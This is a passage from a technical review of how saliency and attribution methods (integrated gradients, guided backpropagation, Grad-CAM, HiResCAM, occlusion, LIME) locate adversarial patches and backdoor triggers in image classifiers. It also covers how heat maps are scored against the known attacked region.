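Completeness fixes the total of the scores but doesn't guarantee that the right pixels receive them. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x′ᵢ − rᵢ = 0 and so always scores zero. The map therefore leaves the black parts of a patch blank even if they matter to the network, for example because they form one side of an edge. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists several variants that replace the black image with noisy images, training examples or adversarial examples to make the method less dependent on the choice of baseline.

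A black baseline also makes the method compare the attacked image with darkness, whereas the test compares it with the clean image. A localised noise attack may change a pixel's brightness by only 1 or 2 per cent, but the formula multiplies by the pixel's full brightness, so some of the credit can go to the blossom's original content instead of the noise. Using the clean image as the baseline would remove this problem but, as explained earlier, would reveal which pixels were attacked.

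If most of the change in the logit happens in the first fifth of the path, as it did for many of the photographs in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, most of the score comes from very dark copies of the image. But an adversarial patch optimised at full brightness may not work the same way when dimmed.

A correctly calculated attribution can still favour one part of a patch over another that is equally necessary. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. Yet setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, assigns half the output to each input. The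 paper calls the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". If x₁ and x₂ were two halves of a patch, a map that highlighted only one half would satisfy completeness but miss half the mask.

Mathematicians have found several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but these results are not conclusive because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each proof fixes the class of methods and the integration path in advance.

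### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation to show what the higher layers of a network respond to. The method produces much cleaner pictures than plain gradients. At each ReLU, the plain gradient passes back the signal from the layers above if the unit was active for this image, and passes back zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal to be positive. A pixel can then stand out only if some path of active units with positive derivatives connects it to the output, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains for its own variant of the method.

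Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at hidden units, so its saliency map can miss a patch that works by removing evidence against the target class. Suppose a hidden unit responds to fur, and each unit of its activity lowers the "soccer ball" logit by 2. Brightening one of the patch's pixels lowers the unit's activity by 3 for each unit of brightness. The plain gradient multiplies −2 by −3 and gives the pixel +6. Guided backpropagation discards the −2 at the hidden unit, so this path adds nothing to the pixel's score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show that the method has this fault and also suffers from saturation.

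The opposite error, marking a patch for the wrong reason, may be a bigger problem for the test. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that, for a small network with random weights and enough filters in the first layer, the guided map approximates the input image whatever class it is supposed to explain. On the order of a thousand filters are enough for a close match when each covers 3 by 3 pixels and three colours. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise, as it should be, because the network has learned nothing.

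The theorem covers random networks, but Nie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a trained one, VGG-16. They gave it a photograph of a tabby cat and computed maps for the top class and for several random classes. The plain gradients changed greatly from class to class, while the guided maps stayed almost the same. This fits the finding by Adebayo's group that randomising a network's weights barely altered its guided maps.

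A patch full of sharp edges therefore tends to show up in a guided map whether or not it caused the prediction. A second map, for a class unrelated to the patch, would reveal this. Faint noise on a blossom is less likely to show up, because the blossom's own edges dominate the map.

### Grad-CAM and the cost of averaging

Grad-CAM works with the output of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Such a layer produces many channels, each of which is a small grid of activations showing how strongly one feature is present at each position. In the notation of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j). The method has two steps:

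αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂z(t)/∂Aₖ(i, j)

G(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

The first step averages the gradient over all Z positions to give each channel a single weight. The second uses those weights to add up the channels at each position and replaces negative totals with zero. A program then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. In the networks Selvaraju's group used for illustration, the grid has 14 by 14 positions, so on an image 224 pixels wide each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels would cover 16 of the 196 positions.

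The averaging in the first step can hide a patch completely. For example, a network might have two positions, one for the patch and one for the background, and two channels. A single layer of weights turns the four activations into the target logit.

| | Weight at patch | Weight at background | Activation at patch | Activation at background | Averaged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | +3 | −5 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
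| Channel 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

The logit is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14, and the patch contributes 12 of it through channel 1. Channel 1 counts for the target class at the patch, with a weight of +3, and against it in the background, with a weight of −5. Grad-CAM averages these weights to −1. It therefore computes −1 × 4 = −4 at the patch, which it sets to 0, and +1 × 2 = 2 in the background, so the map marks only the background. The −5 weight doesn't affect the logit, because channel 1 is inactive in the background, but it makes the patch's score negative.

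In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this fault and proposed a simple repair. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position instead of by an average gradient. In the example, it gives 12 to the patch and 2 to the background. When a network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolution, the HiResCAM scores add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant, if negative scores are kept. Draelos and Carin offer no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as the VGG family, because the gradient can then saturate as it does at the pixels.

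An experiment by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, shows more clearly how much the averaging matters in a trained network. They trained a VGG-like network on ImageNet with part of its first fully connected layer fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows could not affect the output. They then made 100 test images, each with one animal above these rows and another of the same class within them. On average, the Grad-CAM map's size in these rows, measured as the square root of the sum of squared scores, was 22.7 per cent of its size over the whole image. A uniform map would get about 49 per cent, so Grad-CAM partly reflected the rows' lack of influence, but the correct value is zero, which HiResCAM matched exactly.

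Rao and colleagues found the same fault using image grids. When they put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners and arranged the network so that only one of them could affect the output in question, Grad-CAM marked both.

### Evidence that moves away from the patch

The averaging error doesn't occur in the many networks that apply global average pooling after their last convolution, such as ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet. These networks reduce each channel to its average over all positions before the final layer of weights. The gradient is therefore the same at every position in a channel, and averaging it changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps for such networks. The gradients also can't saturate, because they are set by the fixed weights of the last layer. Subramanya and colleagues ran most of their experiments on VGG19, where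 averaging can cause errors, but repeated the main one on a ResNet and a DenseNet, where it can't.

Even with global average pooling, Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place. Each position in the last layer depends on a large area of the photograph, called its receptive field, and the receptive fields of neighbouring positions overlap heavily. A patch can therefore change activations well beyond its borders. Suppose a channel that supports the target class has an activation of 0 everywhere in the clean image, and the patch raises it to 3 at the patch's position and to 5 at a position next to it. Grad-CAM gives the neighbouring position the higher score. This correctly shows where the channel is most active in the last layer, but the patch's pixels caused all of that activation.

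HiResCAM has the same weakness. In the dead-zone experiment, the zeroed weights covered the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last layer, so HiResCAM left the lower 61 per cent of the enlarged map blank. But only the bottom 24 per cent of the image had no influence on the output. Pixels in the band between could still affect it through the receptive fields of the rows above the zeroed ones. In principle, an attacker could change the prediction by placing a patch in that band, and HiResCAM would give every pixel of the patch a score of zero.

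The leak may be modest for ordinary photographs. Rao and colleagues compared a grid whose photographs were fully separated inside the network with one in which receptive fields could reach across the borders, and found very similar results for Grad-CAM and its relatives. Both networks they used, VGG11 and ResNet-18, are fairly shallow. The influence of a patch optimised to dominate the prediction might also spread further than that of an ordinary photograph, and an attacker can deliberately train the patch to do this.

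Rao's group concludes that a test comparing explanation methods at their usual layers measures the choice of layer as well as the method. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last stage of a network, from the final convolution to the logit, while gradient maps usually explain the whole network down to the pixels, which is much harder. When the group also applied integrated gradients at the final layer, the method located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did.

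Guided Grad-CAM, also from Selvaraju and colleagues, multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. The product is zero wherever either map is zero, so it shows a patch only if both methods do.

### Sliding-window occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of an image one after another to find out which of them the classifier depended on. For a window W, the score is the drop in the target logit:

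D(W) = z(t | x′) − z(t | x′ with W covered)

The window then moves a fixed number of pixels, called the stride. A pixel's score is usually the average over the windows that covered it. Occlusion makes large changes to the input, so it avoids the kind of saturation that makes plain gradients fail. In the first example, covering the patch reduces a from 3 to 0 and the logit from 14 to 2, so the patch receives the full 12 points.

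This works only if a single window removes enough of the patch. Suppose any one quarter of the patch is enough to add all 12 points. A window over any one quarter leaves the other three in place, so the logit stays at 14 and the drop is zero. A window over the relevant part of the background lowers the logit by 2, so the map marks the background and leaves the patch blank. Shrikumar and colleagues give a smaller example with two inputs, either of which is enough to saturate the output. Setting one of them to zero leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient for both is also zero.

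Suppose instead that the patch needs all four quarters to have any effect. Covering any one quarter removes all 12 points, so each quarter scores 12 and the four scores add up to 48, four times the patch's actual effect. The map puts 96 per cent of its total score on the patch, compared with a true share of 86 per cent. It locates the patch correctly, but its scores don't divide up the logit as those of integrated gradients do. If a tester scores the map by its share inside the patch, this double counting raises occlusion's result.

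Real patches probably fall between the two cases. A universal patch may contain several copies of the same feature, which would make it more redundant than a patch made for one image. Karmon's single-image squares look more fragile because they are sensitive to small shifts, though shifting a patch isn't the same as covering part of it.

The size of the window largely decides which case applies. Rao's group used a 16 by 16 pixel window with a stride of 8, which covers only one sixteenth of a 64 by 64 patch at a time, so a redundant patch could easily keep its effect. A larger window solves this but blurs the map, because it also covers whatever lies next to the patch. The window's side must be at least the patch's side plus the stride minus one, or 71 pixels here, to guarantee that some window covers the whole patch wherever it lies. But choosing the window to fit the patch uses information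 that nobody would have when explaining an unfamiliar image.

The stride mostly affects the amount of computation. With a window of 16 and a stride of 8, an image 224 pixels wide needs 27 × 27 = 729 runs of the network, whereas a gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass. A longer stride needs fewer runs but makes the map coarser, and may leave no window lined up with the patch.

It also matters whether the drop is measured in the logit or in the probability. Suppose the target class's logit is 10 higher than that of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 99.995 per cent. A window that reduces this lead by 4 lowers the probability only to 99.75 per cent, while one that reduces it by 12 lowers the probability to about 12 per cent. On the probability scale the second window looks more than 300 times as important as the first, although it removed only three times as much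 evidence.

### What covering does to the image

An occluded image is a photograph with a plain square in it, unlike most of the network's training images. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns that a score may fall after such a change simply because the training data contained nothing similar. Yang and colleagues call this an input distribution shift and argue that it makes the cause of a bad result hard to identify, since the problem could be the explanation or the network's response to an unfamiliar image.

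How serious this is depends partly on how the network was trained. The network that Simonyan's group used in 2013 was trained on images with random parts set to zero, so a blank region would have resembled its training data. A network without such training may respond to the square's edges or treat the square as an object. If the target class were a dark, square object such as a loudspeaker, a black square could even add evidence for that class, making the drop too small or negative.

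Occlusion misses some pixels whatever the fill colour. Covering black pixels with a black window changes nothing, so they get a score of zero, as they do in integrated gradients with a black baseline. Grey, blurred or random fills move the problem to other pixels. This can greatly affect results, as it did when Poolpol's group painted patches of breast scans black.

In a localised attack, the tester has the clean pixels and can use them to estimate how much a black occluding square itself affects the target logit. Covering the patch with black and restoring its clean content should lower the logit by similar amounts. If they don't, part of the measured drop comes from the black square.

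### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers many parts of the image at once. For images it usually begins by dividing the photograph into segments of similar colour. It then creates a large number of copies in which it covers a random selection of segments, and runs the network on each. Finally, it fits a linear model to the results, and, as Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, describe, uses the weights of that model as the scores:

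z(t) ≈ w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if LIME has covered it. The output in this case is the logit, but it can also be the probability. Because LIME covers segments in random combinations, it can detect some of the redundancy that occlusion misses. Suppose each quarter of the patch is one segment, the background is another, and each segment is visible in half of the copies, independently of the others.

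If any one quarter is enough, the patch contributes 12 points whenever the first quarter is visible. When LIME covers the first quarter, at least one of the other three is still visible in seven out of eight copies, so the patch contributes 10.5 points on average. The first quarter's weight is the difference, 1.5. If all four quarters are needed, the patch contributes 12 points in one out of eight copies that show the first quarter, an average of 1.5. It contributes nothing when the first quarter is covered, so the weight is again 1.5.

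| | Any quarter is sufficient | All four are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion score for each quarter | 0 | 12 |
| LIME weight for each quarter | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Score for the background, either method | 2 | 2 |
| Patch's share of the total, occlusion | 0% | 96% |
| Patch's share of the total, LIME | 75% | 75% |

LIME highlights the patch in both cases but doesn't distinguish between the cases. The background has a higher weight than any single quarter of the patch, so a user who displays only the top segment would see the background. If the patch formed one segment, its weight would be 12 and the problem would disappear.

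LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original image, which makes it behave more like occlusion. If each segment were visible in 90 per cent of the copies, each quarter of the attacked region would get a weight of about 0.01 when any one quarter is sufficient for the attack, and about 8.7 when all four are necessary. Covering half the segments makes redundancy easier to detect, but it also produces images much further from the network's training photographs than covering one small square does.

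LIME's results depend as much on how it segments the photograph as on how it samples. A garish patch usually differs enough in colour from its surroundings to form its own segments, which helps LIME outline it precisely. Faint noise hardly changes the colours, so the noisy region may be only part of a larger segment, and LIME then gives that whole segment one score. Attacking complete segments, as Göpfert's group did, removes this difficulty if LIME divides the photograph in the same way, but it makes the task easier for LIME than for methods that have to find the region's borders themselves.

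LIME estimates its weights from a random sample, so two runs on the same image can differ. Rao and colleagues found similar sampling noise in RISE, a related method that averages the network's output over random masks. Even with 1,000 masks per image, RISE produced poor maps for about half of their test images, because it also credited pixels that happened to share masks with the important ones.

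## How a heat map is scored against the known region

A heat map of an attacked image can mark pixels outside the attacked region and miss pixels inside it. The usual scores weigh these two errors differently, so two scores can rank the same explanation methods in opposite orders. Some scores measure how closely the heat map matches the mask of the attacked region. Others measure whether the attack still works after the marked pixels are replaced with clean ones.

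### Comparing the heat map with the mask

The energy ratio is the share of the heat map's total score that falls inside the attacked region. If hᵢ is the score of pixel i and mᵢ its value in the mask, then

E = Σᵢ mᵢhᵢ / Σᵢ hᵢ

Subramanya and colleagues used this score for their patches. Arras, Osman and Samek proposed the same formula for synthetic scenes of coloured shapes in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) and called it relevance mass accuracy. The 64 by 64 patch covers 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so a uniform or random heat map has an energy ratio of about 0.082.

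A map can have a high energy ratio without covering much of the region. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of synthetic image benchmarks, treats this as an advantage, because a model may use only some of the pixels that carry information. However, a map that marks only one pixel can also get a perfect score, a weakness that Fresz, Loercher and Huber admit in their own related scores in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024). The correct energy ratio is also not always 1. In the earlier "soccer ball" example, a map that divided the credit correctly would score 0.86.

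Intersection over union, or the Jaccard index, needs a set P of marked pixels instead of continuous scores. If C is the attacked region and the bars count pixels, then

J = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

Intersection over union equals 1 only if the marked area matches the region exactly. Arras and colleagues criticise the measure for favouring maps that cover a whole object, when the classifier may rely on only part of that object. The same criticism applies to an attacked region, since some of its pixels may not matter. The chance level depends on how much of the image the map marks. Marking 4,096 random pixels scores about 0.043, and marking the whole image scores 0.082.

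Göpfert and colleagues also used a likeness based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of pixels where the two masks disagree. With N pixels in the image,

H = 1 − Ham(P, C) / N

When the region is small, most of this score comes from leaving the background unmarked. For the 64 by 64 patch, a map that marks 4,096 random pixels scores 0.85, and one that marks nothing scores 0.92.

Recall is the share of the region that the map finds. Yang and colleagues take the set Tₖ of the k per cent of pixels with the highest scores and compute

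R(k) = |Tₖ ∩ C| / |C|

Random scores give an average recall of k per cent. Recall never falls as k grows, so a recall figure means little unless k is given. If k equals the region's share of the image, recall equals precision, the share of marked pixels that lie in the region. Arras and colleagues call this value rank accuracy.

The area under the ROC curve does not require choosing k. It is the probability that a random pixel inside the region has a higher score than a random pixel outside it, counting ties as half, so its chance level is 0.5 for a region of any size. Baer (2026) includes this score, along with the energy ratio and rank accuracy, in *xaitimesynth*, a toolkit for testing explanations of time series.

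### Two maps that change places

Suppose map A gives a score of 1 to every pixel in a 96 by 96 square that contains the patch, and map B gives a score of 1 to every pixel in a 32 by 32 square inside the patch. Both give 0 everywhere else.

| Score | Map A | Map B | 4,096 random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by the marked pixels | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Energy ratio | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Intersection over union | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
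| Hamming-based likeness | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Map A marks 9,216 pixels, of which 4,096 are in the patch, so its energy ratio and intersection over union are both 4,096 / 9,216. Map B marks 1,024 pixels, all of them in the patch.

Recall is useful to someone who wants to cut the whole attack out of the image, and it favours map A. The energy ratio shows whether the places a map highlights belong to the attack, and it favours map B. Intersection over union measures how well the map outlines the region. It favours map A here, but a square 128 pixels wide would only tie with map B. The Hamming-based likeness counts correctly labelled pixels over the whole image, and map A scores worse on it than a blank map.

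Small scores far from the patch can reverse how the energy ratio ranks two maps. If every unmarked pixel scored 0.1 instead of 0, map B's energy ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.22 and map A's from 0.44 to 0.31. This can happen when a program rescales signed scores to run from 0 to 1, because a pixel that scored zero then gets a positive score.

### Putting the clean pixels back

A recovery test uses a mask S, which is 1 at the pixels the heat map marks, to build a partly restored image from the attacked image x′ and the clean image x:

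x̂ = x′ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

Researchers have mostly used this test on backdoored models, which are trained to give a chosen output whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. But it works for any attack if the tester has kept the clean image. In *What Do You See?*, Lin and colleagues report the recovering rate, the share of restored images that the model assigns to their true label. Yang and colleagues report the remaining attack success, the share that the model still assigns to the target class, so a lower score is better. If the model assigns a restored image to some third class, the restoration counts as a failure in the recovering rate but as a success in Yang and colleagues' score.

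Map A passes this test because it restores the whole patch. It also restores 5,120 pixels around the patch, but these are identical in the two images, so marking them doesn't affect the result. A map that marked the entire image would also pass, so a fair comparison has to restore the same number of pixels for every method. Map B restores a quarter of the patch. If any quarter is enough for the attack, the attack survives, and if all four are necessary, it fails. The recovery test shows whether restoring the marked pixels is enough to undo the attack, which comparing the map with the mask cannot show.

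A tester can't calculate the chance level from a formula, and has to measure it by restoring random pixels and running the model again. Random pixels can score surprisingly well. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of one experiment because random heat maps easily undid the faint triggers on its larger images.

Lin and colleagues also measure the recovering difference, the number of pixels that still differ from the clean image, divided by the number of non-zero pixels in that image. It rises with trigger size, which they take as a sign that explanation methods are bad at finding large triggers. But a 60 by 60 trigger has nine times as many pixels as a 20 by 20 one, so a method that missed the same share of both would leave nine times as many differing pixels.

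The predicted class can change back even when the logits have only partly recovered. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the fractional change in the logits of the source class s and the target class t:

a = (z(s | x̂) − z(s | x′)) / (z(s | x) − z(s | x′))

b = (z(t | x̂) − z(t | x)) / (z(t | x′) − z(t | x))

Here a is the fraction of the source logit's drop that the restoration reverses, and b is the fraction of the target logit's rise that remains. The combined score is the average of a² + (1 − b)² over the images. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 after full recovery. In the earlier two-class example, the patch lowered the source logit from 10 to 5 and raised the target logit from 2 to 6. If the restored image has logits of 5 and 4, the model predicts the source class again, but the combined score is only 0.25 because a is 0 and b is 0.5.

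Yang's group included both classes so that a method could not do well just by suppressing the target class. But because the score squares *a*, it counts a further fall in the source logit as partial recovery. If that logit fell from 5 to 2.5, *a* would be −0.5 and would add 0.25 to the score.

### How natural a restored image is

Ordinary deletion tests, like occlusion, give the network unfamiliar images. Lin, Shafiee and colleagues ran such a test on images with adversarial patches in *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (2019). Their impact score is the share of images in which removing the pixels marked by the explanation method changes the predicted class or at least halves the model's confidence. The score counts a change to any class, so a method could score well because the removal itself disrupted the network's prediction.

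A recovery test avoids this problem when the heat map is right, because restoring the whole region gives exactly the clean photograph. Lin and colleagues conclude that their test avoids it entirely, since clean and triggered images both resemble the training data. For a backdoored model, that is true when the test has restored nothing or everything, but a half-restored image, with a new edge cutting through the trigger, may be unlike anything in the training data.

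Yang and colleagues admit that their test doesn't remove the problem completely. They argue that the problem is small because a restored image is never further from the clean image than the attacked one was, and a faint trigger stays within the range of changes that would not alter an ordinary model's prediction. This argument does not apply to adversarial attacks on ordinary models, because those attacks succeed by altering the prediction. Adversarial patches were also never in the training data, so it is hard to predict how the network will respond to half of one.

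Partial restoration can also be too strict. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the heat map for a backdoored AlexNet, an early image classifier, covered all but a few pixels of a small trigger. The remaining pixels still caused the wrong prediction, so the recovering rate counts this map as a failure despite its high overlap with the trigger.

### Thresholds and bounding boxes

Maps A and B could come from the same heat map, cut at different thresholds. Suppose the patch is near the middle of the image and the scores form a square pyramid, falling from 1 at the patch's centre to 0 at a distance of 96 pixels. A threshold of one half marks a 96 by 96 square, which is map A, and gives an intersection over union of 0.44. A threshold of five sixths marks map B and gives 0.25. A threshold of two thirds marks the patch exactly and gives 1.

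The choice of threshold can also change how real methods rank. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compares relatives of Grad-CAM on photographs at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of each map's maximum. For objects covering less than a tenth of the image, the paper's own compact maps came first at 0.3 and 0.5, but broader maps overtook them at 0.7, where little of the compact maps remained. On the full set, where the marked objects cover 44 per cent of the image, diffuse maps led at every threshold.

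*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) notes that intersection over union can also vary greatly with the number of marked pixels, although fixing that number seems fairer. Göpfert and colleagues let LIME set the number. They took LIME's top segment, then its top two, and so on up to 20, and each time gave the two gradient methods the same number of pixels. This makes the marked areas equal, but their sizes depend on LIME's segments.

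*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) calculates the intersection over union at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. This avoids having to choose a single threshold, but the area can't exceed 0.9, because the thresholds span only 0.9. The paper compares this area directly with scores at single thresholds, so even a perfect map would appear to score 10 per cent lower by area.

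Lin and colleagues get a bounding box by running an edge detector on the heat map and drawing the smallest rectangle that contains every edge it finds, so one bright spot far from the trigger can greatly enlarge the box. They use the same box for the recovery test, where a larger box can only help. On a backdoored ResNet-50 with a 20 by 20 trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an intersection over union of 0.16 but a recovering rate of 100 per cent, because its boxes were large enough to cover the whole trigger. Guided Grad-CAM had 0.62 and 82 per cent.

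### Signed scores, logits and probabilities

The energy ratio needs non-negative scores, because positive and negative scores can cancel and leave a total near zero. A tester can discard the negative scores or take absolute values. For plain gradients, absolute values make more sense, because the sign shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise the logit. A dark pixel with a negative gradient may support the target class just as a bright pixel with a positive gradient does.

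Using BackX, their benchmark of backdoored models, Yang and colleagues restored as many pixels as the trigger contained and found that taking absolute values improved the results of all three gradient-based methods on all three datasets. Grad-CAM's results hardly changed, even though the group had removed the step that discards its negative values. Integrated gradients and related methods benefited less from absolute values on datasets with darker images. Göpfert and colleagues had discarded negative gradients to match their treatment of LIME, which may have put the plain gradient at a disadvantage.

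Fine-grained methods give each pixel three values, one per colour channel, and the tester has to combine them. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best one for each method and each score. Grad-CAM produces a single channel and needs no combining, so picking the best way gives the other methods a small advantage.

Negative scores can be informative. Fresz and colleagues tested methods on mosaics of four photographs and counted negative scores on photographs of other classes as correct. The B-cos method had high precision but a specificity near zero, because it gave hardly any negative scores. No method did well on every measure. In an attacked image, a negative score on the bulldog's body would also be reasonable in a map for "soccer ball", but it would not raise the energy ratio.

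The BackX results also depended on whether a method explained a logit or a probability. Yang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a related method, FullGrad, did better with probabilities, while integrated gradients and its relatives did better with logits. Results for gradient-based methods were mixed, although logits improved their recall of the trigger. The differences were smaller on datasets with more classes, but ImageNet, which has the most classes, also has the largest images, so the number of classes may not be the only reason. Using logits or probabilities for the recovery score itself made little difference within a dataset.

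In the main text, the group recommends using logits for integrated gradients and related methods, but in the appendix it states that it used probabilities. It is therefore unclear which of the two it used for its final ranking of those methods. The group also tried explaining a contrast between classes, which worked about as well as the hand-picked output for FullGrad and the integration methods but less well for the gradient-based ones.

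### Coarse maps and failed attacks

Grad-CAM loses points because its maps are coarse. Suppose the patch exactly covers 16 positions of a 14 by 14 grid, and that these positions score 1 and the others 0. Enlarging the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph spreads some of the score beyond the patch. This lowers the energy ratio to 0.88, or to 0.94 for a patch in the corner, where the score can spread past only two edges. For a patch that is 16 pixels wide and away from the edges of the image, the ratio is 0.56. Fine maps can lose points by leaving gaps inside the patch. A speckled map that marks every second pixel of the patch has an energy ratio of 1 but an intersection over union of only 0.5, which a slight blur might raise considerably.

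The standard recipe discards examples where the attack fails, and Lin, Shafiee and colleagues likewise scored only images whose predicted class had changed to the target. This is reasonable because a region that didn't change the prediction isn't its cause. Including failed attacks would also lower a method's score even though the method is no worse. If a fifth of attacks fail, a method with an average energy ratio of 0.80 on successful attacks and 0.10 on failed ones scores 0.66 overall.

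Including failed attacks in a recovery test has the opposite effect, because if the model's prediction never left the source class, the image counts as recovered whatever the heat map shows. Discarding failures avoids both errors but can leave each network with a different set of images, so researchers have to report the share of successful attacks beside the score, as Subramanya and colleagues do.

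## Results on ordinary patches and localised noise

Grad-CAM usually marks an adversarial patch when the attacker optimised it only to change the prediction. Plain gradients mostly miss such patches on convolutional networks. LIME has ranked both first and last in comparisons of explanation methods. The results also depend on the target class, the shape of the attacked region and the type of network.

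### Grad-CAM and the choice of target class

In the largest experiment, Subramanya and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images on a VGG19 network. On average, 76.3 per cent of the Grad-CAM score for the target class fell inside the patch, against a chance level of 8.2 per cent. They also tried an untargeted attack and three other networks, always making a new patch for each image.

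| Network | Attack | Images | Attack succeeded | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Targeted | 50,000 | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG19 | Untargeted | 50,000 | 99.94% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Targeted | 5,000 | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Targeted | 5,000 | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| GAIN | Targeted | not given | 94.3% | 37.9% |

In another run, with the patch in the top-left corner, Grad-CAM assigned 77.0 per cent of the score to that corner and only 1.7 per cent to the untouched top-right corner, so it wasn't simply marking corners.

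The lower figures for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 may come partly from their coarse maps. The last layer of each network has only 7 by 7 positions, so even a map that marked exactly the four positions under the patch would have an energy ratio of about 0.88 after smooth enlargement. The untargeted result probably has a different cause, since the main object may support the new class too.

GAIN is a version of VGG19 trained with object outlines to improve its Grad-CAM maps. Subramanya's group attacked it with patches on PASCAL VOC 2012, a 20-class photograph collection, and always targeted the network's least likely class. Grad-CAM gave these patches 37.9 per cent of its score, while sliding-window occlusion gave them 80.4 per cent on the same network. The patches clearly influenced the prediction strongly, so Grad-CAM probably understated their effect. The training with outlines may have contributed,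 because a patch isn't an object, but GAIN also differs from the other networks in its data and classes.

The occlusion result also suggests that these patches weren't very redundant. The group describes the occluding box as 11 by 11 pixels, about 3 per cent of a patch's area, and covering so little of a redundant patch would have made hardly any difference. But the energy ratio doesn't show how large the drops were, so this is only weak evidence.

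The most surprising results come from universal patches, one for each of GAIN's 20 classes. Grad-CAM put an average of 70 per cent of its score on the patch, and 98.2 per cent for "tv". But it put 0.0 per cent on the "bus" patch, which produced that class on 92.6 per cent of the test images. The "plant" patch received 1.1 per cent and succeeded on 98.7 per cent of images, and the "horse" patch received 16.9 per cent and succeeded on 99.9 per cent.

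The group hadn't trained any of these patches to stay out of the heat map. It used the same network and explanation method throughout, so changing the target class was enough to turn a near-perfect result into a complete miss. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients could be responsible, since it can hide a patch completely in networks like VGG19. Running HiResCAM on the same images would help check this. Whatever the cause, a test that uses only one target class may measure a peculiarity of that class.

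### Gradients that point elsewhere

Karmon and colleagues looked at which pixels would have to change for the network to classify an attacked image correctly again. They put each of 28 universal squares in the bottom-right corner of each of 100 photographs, making 2,800 images. They then altered each whole image in small gradient steps, either towards the source class or away from the target class, until they had undone the attack. They added up the absolute changes at each pixel and found the 42-by-42-pixel window, the same size as the square, that had changed most.

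This window rarely overlapped the square. When the group used squares with normal pixel values and ranked windows by their total change, the two overlapped in 5.2 to 5.4 per cent of cases. In the other six comparisons, where the group ranked windows by their highest single value or used squares with values outside the normal range, the figure was between 0.13 and 0.7 per cent.

The group gives no chance level, but we can work one out. If the window slides one pixel at a time across an image 299 pixels wide, it has 258 × 258 = 66,564 possible positions. Of these, 42 × 42 = 1,764 overlap a square in the corner, so a random window would overlap it about 2.7 per cent of the time. The best results are therefore about twice chance, and the rest are well below chance.

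Scores could fall below chance even if the square affected the network's output, because gradients on ordinary photographs tend to be strongest around the main object and Karmon's group kept its squares away from that object. A fairer comparison would measure how often the most active window falls in the same corner when that corner contains an inert pattern.

The test is whether an explanation finds the cause of a prediction, but these gradients also show how to change the prediction through many small adjustments, which needn't remove the cause. In one example, a square placed in a picture of a killer whale changed the prediction to "baseball". Gradient steps towards "killer whale" changed the square, but they also strengthened features of the whale's body. In another, a square changed the prediction for a sports car to "iPod", and the steps sharpened the front of the car while leaving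 the square almost untouched. Restoring the square's clean pixels would have undone either attack.

Steps away from the target class are closer to what the test is meant to measure, but they missed the square just as often. This may be partly because a small change to a saturated patch barely lowers the target logit.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, made a more direct measurement by computing a single gradient map of the attacked image for the wrong class that the network predicted. They also compared vision transformers with ResNets. A vision transformer divides the image into square tiles, here 16 by 16 pixels, and repeatedly updates its description of each tile with a weighted average over all the tiles, using weights called attention. Gu's group trained two transformers, DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, and two ResNets of similar size with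 identical settings, then attacked them with untargeted patches.

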